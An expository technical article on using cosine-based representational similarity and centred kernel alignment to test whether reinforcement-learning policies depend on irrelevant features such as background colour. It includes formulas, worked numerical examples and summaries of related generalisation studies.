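# Representation similarity as a test of whether a policy's internal states depend on irrelevant input features

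## What is compared, and how the similarity scores are computed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from reward which actions to take in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot. Its policy is the function that maps what it observes to its choice of action. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network, and its input is often an image. A trained policy may collect nearly all the reward in training and then fail when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the background colour. Representation similarity scores are one way to look for the cause inside the network. Researchers record the network's internal activity for the same situations on different backgrounds, then check whether activity is more similar between situations that share a background or between situations that share a goal.

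### Policies, environment variants and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process. The "context" is a seed or a list of settings that fixes such things as the colours, the layout, the start or the goal location at the beginning of an episode (one run of the task) and stays the same until the episode ends. Each context yields one environment variant. The policy trains on one set of variants, and researchers then test it, without further training, on variants it has not seen. The generalisation gap is the difference in average return, where return means the total reward of an episode:

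$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal{M}$ the full set of variants, $C_{train}$ and $C_{test}$ the training and testing contexts, and $R$ the average return. A gap of zero does not prove that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably also have a gap of zero, since it does badly in both training and testing, and they recommend using the gap in addition to test performance.

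*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid world to show how a background colour can produce such a gap. The agent must reach a green square at the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training variants has a different starting arm and background colour, and the test uses a white background. The colour is irrelevant because changing it affects neither the best actions nor the attainable reward. Suppose the background is blue when the agent starts in the northern arm. An agent that has learned the shortest routes then sees blue only in states where the best action is to move down. Its experience fits two rules equally well, "move towards the green square" and "on blue, move down". The second rule relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data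 but not in general, and it doesn't cover the white test background.

More varied experience removes the correlation between colour and action. The agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next, so if it wanders before heading for the centre, it sees all four arms in blue, and blue then occurs with all four actions. *Explore-Go* (2024), which contains an earlier account of the same example, argues that training on many states with the same best action but different colours makes the network more likely to learn a function that does not depend on colour.

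The return on white backgrounds shows whether the policy fails there, but not why. The policy may have learned the colour rule, or it may have learned the right rule but fail because an unfamiliar background disturbs the early layers that locate the agent. Either would produce the same gap in return, which is why it is useful to examine the network's internal states.

### The procedure, step by step

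The first step is to choose which layer to compare. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of hidden activations, one number per unit. The later part of the network, which turns these activations into an action, is the readout. According to *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), most similarity methods compare the last hidden layer, whose activations $h(x)$ need only one more step, $Wh(x) + b$, to become the output. Layers nearer the input pixels will probably encode colour even in a policy that never acts on it, so a finding at one layer does not carry over to the others.

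(2) The next step is to render the same situations in several variants. For the cross grid, this involves placing the agent at the end of each arm on each of the four backgrounds, which gives sixteen images. On the shortest training routes, colour and best action coincide, so grouping images by one also groups them by the other. Most of the sixteen combinations never occur on those routes, so including them makes it possible to tell the two groupings apart. Two images of the same situation in different variants are called paired states. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) has a larger set of this kind, with about 800 aligned frames from a car-racing game in which the grass is green in one variant and red in the other.

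Some environments don't allow this step. In many benchmarks, a random seed determines the whole level, so layout, colours and obstacles change together. Kirk and colleagues argue that such purely generated environments limit how precise research can be, and recommend adding factors that the experimenter can control one at a time.

In the third step, the researcher runs every image through the trained network with its weights fixed and stacks the resulting activation vectors into a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows for the states and $p$ columns for the units. If the network has a memory, its activations in a state also depend on the route that led there, so the researcher must also decide how to handle different routes to the same state. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) averages over the routes, so that each state contributes one mean vector.

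(4) Compute the similarity of the states, by one of the formulas below.

The fifth step is to group the results by colour and by a label for what matters to the task. In the cross grid the goal never moves, so this label has to be the best action. In Four Rooms, another grid world that Weltevrede and colleagues use, the goal location changes between variants, so it can serve as the label.

### Cosine similarity and the similarity matrix

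Let $x_i$ be row $i$ of $X$, let $\bar{x}$ be the average of all $n$ rows, and let $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ be the centred activations of state $i$. The cosine similarity of states $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i \cdot \tilde{x}_j}{\|\tilde{x}_i\| \, \|\tilde{x}_j\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means that both states depart from the average in the same direction, 0 that their departures are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. Centring matters because the units of many networks output only zero or positive numbers. Without centring, all the vectors point into the same region of the space, and every pair of states looks similar.

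Which states go into the average also matters. Subtracting one average over all backgrounds preserves the differences between colours. Subtracting separate averages for the blue and red images would remove whatever all images of the same colour have in common, and so would remove the simplest form of grouping by colour.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) collects the values $S_{ij}$ in a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix. Neuroscientists developed it to compare activity across brain regions, subjects and species. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) apply it to maze agents in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They explain that the matrix describes how similar a layer's representations of the states are to one another, regardless of the number and order of the layer's units, so researchers can compare networks of different designs. Researchers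 can either average $S_{ij}$ over chosen groups of pairs or compare the whole matrix with another.

For the colour question, give each state a colour label $c_i$ and a goal label $g_i$. Two averages then carry the comparison:

$$A_{goal} = \mathrm{mean}\{S_{ij} : g_i = g_j,\ c_i \neq c_j\}$$

$$A_{colour} = \mathrm{mean}\{S_{ij} : c_i = c_j,\ g_i \neq g_j\}$$

States group by colour if $A_{colour}$ is larger than $A_{goal}$, and by goal location if $A_{goal}$ is larger. The calculation excludes pairs that share both labels because they would raise both averages.

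Halvagal and colleagues use a somewhat different reference. Both before and after training, they compare the average similarity of pairs that share a label with the average over all pairs. The measurement before training is worth copying in colour experiments, because two images with the same background agree in most of their pixels. A network with random weights may well group them by colour already, in which case training did not create the grouping.

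Labels can also overlap. In the maze of Halvagal and colleagues, one label groups states that are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, and another groups states with the same best action. The best action is the same for 62% of the pairs that are equivalent by symmetry, so a network organised by symmetry will show some grouping by action too. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are equivalent by symmetry. Readers need these percentages to tell which of two overlapping labels accounts for a high average similarity.

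A high $A_{goal}$ can also arise simply because the network maps every input to nearly the same vector. *ConTraIRL* (2026), a study of learning reward functions from expert behaviour, checks for this collapse with a second set of pairs. It reports high cosine similarity between expert states that share the relevant factor and the task phase but differ in another factor, and lower similarity when the phase differs. A collapsed network would give high similarity in both cases.

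### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses the comparison of two sets of activations into one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as an index for neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two activation matrices with $n$ rows each. The calculation begins with the kernel matrices

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}$$

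whose entries $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are the dot products of states $i$ and $j$ in the two sets. The centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, in which $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of $n$ ones, subtracts the averages. The products $HKH$ and $HLH$ are the kernel matrices one would get from activations whose columns already have an average of zero. The next quantity is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence:

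$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. In this case it equals the sum, over all pairs $i$ and $j$, of the entry of $HKH$ times the matching entry of $HLH$. It is large when the pairs of states that are similar in $X$ are also similar in $Y$. Write $h_{KL}$ for this value, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the values that the same formula gives when each matrix is compared with itself. The score is then

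$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}$$

CKA is thus a cosine similarity once more, this time between two whole matrices written out as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 when the two centred kernel matrices are proportional and 0 when no unit in $X$ has any linear correlation with any unit in $Y$. For activations with centred columns Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent form that avoids the $n \times n$ matrices:

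$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

This score uses plain dot products, whereas RSA's matrix uses cosines. States far from the average therefore weigh more than states close to it, and a single outlier can change the result a lot.

CKA stays the same under three changes to the activations. Rotating or reflecting all the rows of $X$ by a matrix $U$ with $UU^{\top} = I$ leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, because $XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. Reordering the units is a special case. Multiplying all activations by the same number has no effect because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Adding the same vector to every row has no effect because centring removes it.

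Scaling some units more than others does change the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity with a theorem that an index unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two full-rank sets of activations once a layer has at least as many units as there are states. Such an index would therefore be useless for wide layers. However, the sensitivity also means that CKA can differ between networks that behave identically. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* gives an example with units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the hidden activations but leaves every output of the network the same.

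Of the three invariances, invariance to a constant shift matters most for a test of background colour. Suppose that changing the background from blue to red adds the same vector to the activations for every situation. The states may then group strongly by colour in a similarity matrix over all images, yet CKA between the blue and red activation matrices is exactly 1. A high CKA across backgrounds means that the network arranges the situations relative to one another in the same way on both, but the activations themselves may still depend on colour.

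CKA also requires row $i$ of both matrices to come from the same input or from paired states, though the matrices may have different numbers of columns. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ alone rearranges the entries of $L$ but not those of $K$, so the score no longer compares representations of matching inputs or states. This is a problem when comparing training levels with held-out levels of a video game, because the frames in one set have no counterparts in the other.

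Where exact pairs do not exist, researchers can sometimes construct approximate ones. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) compares photographs, paintings and sketches inside CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. No sketch corresponds to a particular photograph, so the paper averages the activations of all images of a class within each style. Row $i$ might then hold the mean activation for photographs of dogs in one matrix and for sketches of dogs in the other. Averaging restores the correspondence between rows but removes all variation within a class.

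### Other kernels, and the problem of few samples

A common alternative to the dot product for filling $K$ and $L$ is the radial basis function kernel, $k(x_i, x_j) = \exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. The kernel is near 1 for states that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples. They found that both kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and linear CKA has become the usual choice.

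The ordinary estimate has a more serious defect when there are few states and many units. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths, so the kernel matrix of any such set has large, nearly equal numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated sets therefore produce similar matrices, even though the diagonal contains only each state's similarity with itself.

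*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two random matrices. When both have $P$ columns and $N$ rows, it reduces to $P/(P + N + 1)$. With 512 units (columns) and 100 states (rows), the score is about 0.84 even though the two matrices are unrelated. With about 10,000 states, it falls to about 0.05.

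The remedy is an unbiased estimate of HSIC. Write $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ for the kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_U(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}\right]$$

The second and third terms do the centring that $H$ does in the ordinary version. The formula needs at least four states. Substituting it into the definition of CKA gives the debiased score, which can be as low as −1. Unrelated activations should score around zero.

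Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose towards its maximum as the number of columns grew, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. They then compared the layers of image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, and shuffled the rows of the recordings as a control. For MEG recordings, ordinary CKA was the same with and without shuffling. For fMRI recordings, it was only slightly higher in the true order. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled rows and slightly positive for the fMRI data in the true order.

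A shuffled control of this kind is a permutation null, meaning the scores obtained after deliberately breaking the pairing. It is easy to compute and provides a baseline for judging a CKA value. *MiniWAM* (2026), a paper on models that predict future observations along with actions, reports debiased CKA for exactly paired activations next to a random-pair control, and attributes alignment to training only if it exceeds the control. The number of frames can also overstate the amount of independent data, because successive frames of one episode are nearly identical. A thousand of them may hold only as much information as a few dozen separate situations.

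### Three comparisons with one formula

Papers report "CKA" or "representational similarity" for comparisons that test different things, so readers cannot tell from the score's name which comparison a paper made.

A comparison of two variants within one network takes $X$ from the situations on blue and $Y$ from the same situations on red. Kempf and colleagues do this with their image styles. A high score means that the network arranges the situations the same way on both backgrounds, up to the rotation, scaling and shift described above. Only this comparison gives direct evidence of how one policy responds to a change of colour.

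To compare two networks, researchers feed the same inputs to both. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA for this purpose and used it to match the layers of networks initialised with different random weights. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* likewise measures the similarity of two training runs on the same states. A high score means that the two networks organise these inputs alike, but both may organise them by colour. A low score between a policy that generalises and one that fails to generalise does not show that colour is the difference, since the two may differ in many other ways.

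The third kind of comparison is between activations and a model of the task that the researchers specify. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) counts the actions $D_{ij}$ needed to get from place $i$ to place $j$ in a maze, builds a kernel matrix with entries $\gamma^{D_{ij}}$, and computes its alignment with the kernel matrix of each layer. The score depends on $\gamma$, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. The paper calls the measure probably imperfect for its purpose, especially in tree-shaped mazes. The result also always depends on the model chosen. A layer that aligns well with distances in the maze might align still better with a matrix that has a 1 for every pair of the same colour, and the only way to find out is to compute that alignment too.

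### From grouping to the gap: three claims

When a policy fails on a new background and its hidden states group by colour, one possible explanation is that it fails because it relies on colour. That explanation contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **Feature present:** the activations of the layer carry information about the colour.
- **Feature used:** the policy's actions depend on the colour.
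- **Feature responsible:** this dependence causes the loss of return in unseen variants.

If the states group by colour, this supports the claim that the activations encode colour, provided that the states are properly paired and the score exceeds its controls. The activations may encode colour even without this grouping, because colour may occupy a few directions that add little to the overall similarity. A more direct test is to train a small second network to predict the colour from the activations. *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions* (2022) applies this kind of test to control tasks with moving backgrounds, training the second network to identify the environment. The better it does so, the more irrelevant information the activations contain. The relevant information is measured separately, by training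 the second network to predict the true state.

Whether the policy uses the feature depends on the readout. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that shifting some activations along one direction does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction. A policy may therefore have two well-separated clusters of states, one per colour, and choose the same action in both. Testing whether it uses colour requires changing the colour in the image, or the colour component of the activations, and checking whether the action changes.

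A policy can change its actions with colour and lose no reward. In an open grid, for example, "up" and "right" may be equally good first moves, so a policy can prefer one on blue and the other on red without doing worse. Unseen variants may also differ from the training variants in layout, which may then explain the whole gap in return between them. To show that dependence on colour causes the gap, an experiment would have to remove that dependence, keep everything else the same, and find that the lost return is recovered.

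Kempf and colleagues report a case from image classification in which bringing the representations of different image styles closer together did not improve accuracy. CLIP represented quick line drawings separately from other images, and it recognised only 1.7% of the drawings whose classes it had not seen in that style. The researchers suspected that captions naming the drawing style were the cause, so they retrained the model with captions that named only the object. The drawings then lay closer to the other images in the final layer, but accuracy on the unseen classes was 0.7%. CKA between the drawings and the other styles remained low in the intermediate layers, where Kempf and colleagues are now looking for the cause of the failure.

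## A small worked case: two background colours and four goal locations

The coloured cross of Weltevrede and colleagues is small enough to examine number by number. The policy observes a grid of 5 × 5 cells with three colour values per cell, which makes 75 numbers. Every cell has the background colour except the goal, which is dark green, and the agent's own cell, which is dark red. The training backgrounds are blue, green, red and magenta. The four test variants have the same starting positions on a white background. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves earn 0, and episodes last at most 20 steps. A network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units turns the 75 numbers into a choice of move.

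### Returns on the coloured cross

The baseline agent uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns mainly from the moves its current policy makes. Once that policy has found the shortest routes, PPO trains on little else, and on those routes the background colour predicts the right move. Across 100 training runs with different random seeds, PPO learned all four training variants but did not generalise to the white background. The paper's appendix describes this more mildly as a failure to generalise "consistently", so some runs may have transferred and others not, which an average over seeds would hide.

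Explore-Go, the paper's proposed method, has the agent make between 0 and 8 random moves at the beginning of each episode. PPO then treats the position the agent has reached as the start and learns only from what follows. The agent therefore practises reaching the goal from all four arms on all four backgrounds, so colour no longer predicts the move. Explore-Go learned more slowly than plain PPO, ended with a similar training return and did significantly better on the white background.

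Neither agent saw white in training, so its novelty alone cannot explain why one did better. However, besides changing the correlation between colour and move, Explore-Go gives the network four times as many distinct images, and more varied training may improve performance on unfamiliar input for reasons unrelated to colour. *Explore-Go* only speculates that the greater diversity of states is the cause.

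Results from other environments also suggest that several factors affect generalisation. In Four Rooms, with 200 training variants and 200 test variants that had new doorway positions, Explore-Go improved the test return of both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the return of each action. A rival method that kept exploring throughout training covered more states than Explore-Go but generalised worse, and its predictions of return were less accurate. Wrong predictions can create new spurious correlations while the extra states remove old ones. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, *Explore-Go* found no clear difference from PPO in eleven, a possible improvement in three and a possible loss in two.

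Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical argument for why variety helps. They consider transformations $g$ of a state $x$ that leave the best action unchanged, and suppose that training covers only some of them. For the average output $\bar f$ of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks, they use the bound

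$$|\bar f(x) - \bar f(\psi(g)x)| \le \kappa\, C(x)$$

where $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that carries out the transformation, $C(x)$ does not depend on $g$, and $\kappa$ is the largest distance from any transformation to the nearest one in training. Their example is a robot arm whose shoulder can sit at any angle around the goal. With four evenly spaced training angles $\kappa$ is about 0.77, and with eight it is about 0.39, so the bound on the change in output halves. The theorem does not cover the white background, because it assumes transformations that preserve the length of the input vector, and a white image is a longer vector than a blue one.

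The paper reports only returns for the cross. Neither the paper nor its appendices contain similarity scores, so readers can't tell from them whether PPO's hidden states group by colour.

There also seems to be no published study that computes CKA for one policy and groups the results by both background colour and goal location. Several come close. *R3L* (2024) and *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) compare car-racing frames that differ only in the colour of the ground, but the activations come from separately trained networks. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same agent 20 motions on varied video backgrounds and checks by eye whether the points cluster by motion on a two-dimensional plot. *Learning to Abstract Visuomotor Mappings using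 Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) correlates an agent's average hidden state at each cell of a 9 × 9 grid across two contexts, but the contexts differ in what the keys do rather than in colour.

### Scores for the images before any training

The published colour values can be used to compute similarity scores for the input images themselves, as a baseline for the trained layers. The scores below use the sixteen images that show the agent at the end of each arm on each training background, with the average image subtracted from each. Pairs with the same background and different arms have an average cosine of 0.94, while pairs with the same arm, and therefore the same best move, on different backgrounds have an average cosine of −0.30. The images group strongly by colour, as expected when the background fills 23 of the 25 cells.

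CKA between any two backgrounds, with images paired by the agent's position, is nevertheless exactly 1. On a fixed background, moving the agent changes only the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. All positions are therefore equally far apart, on blue as on red. If $a$ is the agent's colour and $b$ the background colour, both as vectors of three numbers, the centred kernel matrix is

$$HKH = \|a - b\|^2 H$$

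A different background changes only the factor in front of $H$, and CKA does not depend on that factor. The same holds for white. CKA on raw pixels therefore gives a perfect score when the background changes, even though PPO fails under that change.

### A constructed layer with three units

Hidden layers need not inherit these scores, because each layer can amplify some differences and discard others. The following example is invented and does not come from a trained network. It has two background colours, blue ($c = 1$) and red ($c = -1$), and, unlike the cross, four goal locations, at the corners of a square around the agent. The goal is to the right if $g_x = 1$ and to the left if $g_x = -1$, and it is above if $g_y = 1$ and below if $g_y = -1$. A hidden layer with three units produces the activations

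$$h = (3c,\; g_x,\; g_y)$$

The average over all eight states is zero, so centring changes nothing, and every vector has the squared length 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The 28 pairs of states have only five different cosines:

| Pair of states | Number of pairs | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, goals differ in one coordinate | 8 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Same colour, opposite goals | 4 | 7 | 0.64 |
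| Different colours, same goal | 4 | −7 | −0.64 |
| Different colours, goals differ in one coordinate | 8 | −9 | −0.82 |
| Different colours, opposite goals | 4 | −11 | −1.00 |

Pairs that share only the colour have an average similarity of $A_{colour} = 0.76$, while pairs that share only the goal average $A_{goal} = -0.64$, so the states group by colour.

To compute CKA between the colours, put the four blue states into a matrix $X$ and the four red states into $Y$, with the goals in the same order. The first column of $X$ is 3 throughout and that of $Y$ is −3 throughout. Centring subtracts each column's average, after which the two matrices are identical:

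$$HX = HY = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

CKA is therefore 1 despite the strong grouping by colour, because the blue and red representations differ only in their averages, which centring removes. If the 3 were 300, the cosines would be almost exactly 1 within a colour and −1 between colours, and CKA would still be 1.

CKA falls if the colour changes how the activations for the four goals are arranged relative to one another. Suppose that on red the layer keeps only the horizontal coordinate, giving activations $(-3, g_x, 0)$. Then $\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2 = 16$, the two norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{32}$ and 4, and CKA is $16/(4\sqrt{32}) = 0.71$. If instead the layer keeps only the product of the coordinates, giving activations $(-3, g_x g_y, 0)$, it records which diagonal of the square the goal lies on but not which end. The product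 has no linear correlation with $g_x$ or $g_y$ over the four goals, so CKA is 0.

Four goals are far too few for a real test. Shuffling the rows of the original red states into all 24 possible orders leaves CKA at 1 for eight orders and lowers it to 0.5 for the other sixteen, so one random pairing in three gets a perfect score. Debiased CKA does not help, since it treats the four goals as a sample from a larger set. For the three cases in which ordinary CKA is 1, 0.71 and 0, the debiased values are 1, 0.5 and −1. A real experiment would need many more situations, for example several agent positions for each goal.

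### Two readouts of the same activations

Now let the policy choose between moving right and moving left, with a reward of 1 for moving towards the goal. It moves right if the readout is positive and left if it is negative. Consider two readouts, where $h_1$ is the colour coordinate and $h_2$ the horizontal goal coordinate:

$$r_{blind}(h) = h_2, \qquad r_{sensitive}(h) = h_2 + 0.2\,h_1$$

The colour-blind readout gives 1 for goals on the right and −1 for goals on the left. The colour-sensitive readout gives 1.6 for right and −0.4 for left on a blue background, and 0.4 and −1.6 on a red one. All the signs are correct, so both policies earn the full reward in training.

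Suppose that a new background, yellow, produces a colour coordinate of 6 and leaves the other two units unchanged. The colour-blind readout still gives 1 for goals on the right and −1 for goals on the left. The colour-sensitive readout gives 2.2 and 0.2, so this policy always moves right and misses both goals on the left. Its generalisation gap is 0.5, while the colour-blind policy's is zero. Yet the two policies have identical hidden activations for every input, so any score computed from this layer alone is the same for both, including the cosines and the CKA between blue and yellow, which is 1.

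The colour-sensitive policy makes mistakes only when the colour coordinate is above 5 or below −5, so a test with a single new colour at 4 would not reveal the problem. By one simple measure, white is an extreme colour for the networks trained on the cross. A white background sets 69 of the 75 inputs to 1, compared with 23 for blue, green or red and 46 for magenta. Some hidden units may therefore take values on white that they never took in training.

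The next table adds other ways a new background could change the layer. It gives CKA with the blue states and the number of goals, out of four, for which each policy moves in the right direction.

| Activations on the new background | CKA with blue | Colour-blind readout | Colour-sensitive readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(6, g_x, g_y)$ | 1.00 | 4 | 2 |
| $(-3, g_x, 0)$ | 0.71 | 4 | 4 |
| $(6, 1, g_y)$ | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |
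| $(-3, g_x g_y, 0)$ | 0.00 | 2 | 2 |
| $(-3, -g_x, g_y)$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

CKA is 0.71 in both the second and third rows, although the result is perfect in the second and half the goals are lost in the third. The layer in the second row has lost the vertical coordinate, which this task does not need, while the layer in the third has lost the horizontal coordinate, the only one that matters. Both losses give the same CKA because its calculation does not take the task into account.

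In the last row, the new background swaps left and right inside the layer. CKA is 1 because a reflection preserves all distances between states, but both policies move away from every goal. Ignoring reflections and rotations makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, since each has a readout fitted to its own units. A single policy has one fixed readout, so a rotation that CKA ignores can change every action. Plain cosines are sensitive to rotations and reflections, which is a weakness when comparing separately trained networks. The two networks that *R3L* compares differ in random seed as well as grass colour, and the seed alone could make their activations for matching frames dissimilar.

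Retraining the readout while keeping the earlier layers fixed can show which part of a network accounts for a difference in generalisation. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a small version of Four Rooms with 40 training variants. They trained DQN agents for 500,000 steps, reducing the share of random moves over either the first 50,000 steps or the whole run. The agents that explored longer did better on unseen variants. The researchers then froze the network up to its first fully connected layer, replaced everything after it with a single linear layer, and trained that layer only on data from the shortest routes. The rebuilt agents recovered the originals' test performance, including the advantage of those that had explored longer.

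The advantage must therefore have come from the frozen layers. In the example's notation, longer exploration had changed $h$, whereas the colour-blind and colour-sensitive policies differ only in $r$. Some unseen variants in that experiment changed only the agent's starting position and direction, and others also had new doorway positions. None changed a colour, so the result does not establish what happens with colour. On the coloured cross, a readout trained only on the shortest routes could learn to use colour again if the frozen layers still encoded it.

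### What the example implies for the three claims

For the claim that the layer contains the colour, the cosines are sufficient evidence here. Their absence would not be evidence against it. Replace the factor 3 by a weight $w$, and the two averages become

$$A_{colour} = \frac{w^2 - 2/3}{w^2 + 2}, \qquad A_{goal} = \frac{2 - w^2}{w^2 + 2}$$

The states group by colour only when $w$ is above about 1.15. At $w = 0.1$, the sign of the first unit still gives the colour without error, and a later layer could multiply that unit's value by any factor. But $A_{goal}$ is 0.99 and $A_{colour}$ is −0.33, so the layer looks as if it has discarded the colour.

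For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow spoken or written commands, adds linear probes to its similarity analysis. These are simple classifiers trained to predict the visual setting from the activations. With the paper's own training method, the probe's accuracy was closer to chance, but the paper notes that this does not prove that all information about the visual setting is gone.

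The chosen move is a coarse test of whether the policy uses the colour. For each goal location, the colour-sensitive policy chooses the same move on blue and red, although its readout shifts by 1.2. If it drew its moves at random, moving right with probability given by the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-r})$, it would move towards a goal on the right with probability 0.83 on blue and 0.60 on red. The colour-blind policy would do so with probability 0.73 on both. Action probabilities can therefore show that a policy uses the colour before any new background makes it fail. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests how maze agents behave when colours are changed.

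The cause of the lost return is harder to establish. Two policies in the table lose the same two goals on a background with colour coordinate 6. One has the colour-sensitive readout and intact goal coordinates. The other has the colour-blind readout, but its horizontal coordinate is stuck at 1. Setting the colour coordinate to 0 before the readout lets the first policy reach all four goals but recovers neither of the second policy's lost goals. The first policy fails because its readout uses the colour coordinate, while the second fails because the new background has damaged the information about the goal, which is the other explanation for PPO's failure on white.

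Changing the training data is a less direct way to test the cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a robot that takes a book from a shelf. The demonstrations contained two strategies in equal numbers, each more frequent with one background colour. On a white background, the policy often pulled the target book out horizontally even when another book lay on top of it, so the top book fell. The policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. The researchers found that the demonstrations of horizontal pulling on white drove the failures, and they rebalanced the data. Success rose to 84%. This supports the claim that the link between background and strategy caused much of the loss, and the test did not require measuring hidden activations. However, rebalancing also changes how often the policy sees each strategy, so the recovery does not isolate the effect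 of colour as cleanly as setting one coordinate to zero.

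## Navigation agents: states grouped by goal, by position and by action

In the worked example, the input showed where the goal was. Many navigation tasks hide the goal, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. Its hidden activations should then change when the goal moves, even though the input stays the same. A high similarity score is therefore desirable when only the background has changed, but it can be a sign of a problem when the goal has moved.

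### When low similarity is the aim

In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) studied meta-reinforcement learning, in which agents adapt to a new task within a few episodes. They compared a standard policy network with one that has additional "neuromodulator" units, whose output multiplies the signals of the ordinary units and can weaken them, switch them off or reverse their sign. For the similarity analysis, both networks used CAVIA, a method that appends a short list of context parameters to the network's input. These parameters start at zero in every new task, and a few gradient steps adjust them while the network's weights stay fixed.

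Two of the environments involve navigation. In the first, a point moves across a plane towards a goal whose location varies by task. The agent observes only its own position, and its reward at each step is the negative squared distance to the goal. The second, the CT-graph, is a tree in which the agent chooses a branch at every fork. One of the end states gives a reward of 1, and which one varies by task.

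The researchers computed CKA between the activations for each pair of tasks, layer by layer, and plotted the scores as heat maps. Activations were similar across tasks before adaptation and began to differ after a few gradient steps. On the plane, they differed in both networks, and both performed about equally well. In the CT-graph, the neuromodulated network developed larger differences between tasks than the standard one and reached the rewarded end state more often.

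Low similarity is desirable here because the same position calls for different moves when the goal is elsewhere. The readout weights are fixed, so identical activations in the last hidden layer would produce identical moves. But activations can differ without lowering CKA. In the standard network, the context parameters add the same vector to the first hidden layer's input at every position. CKA ignores constant shifts, so the score can fall at that layer only when the units set negative values to zero. Multiplication by the neuromodulators rearranges the activations more directly. Part of the difference in CKA may therefore come from the design of the two networks, and the standard network may carry more information about the goal than its heat maps suggest.

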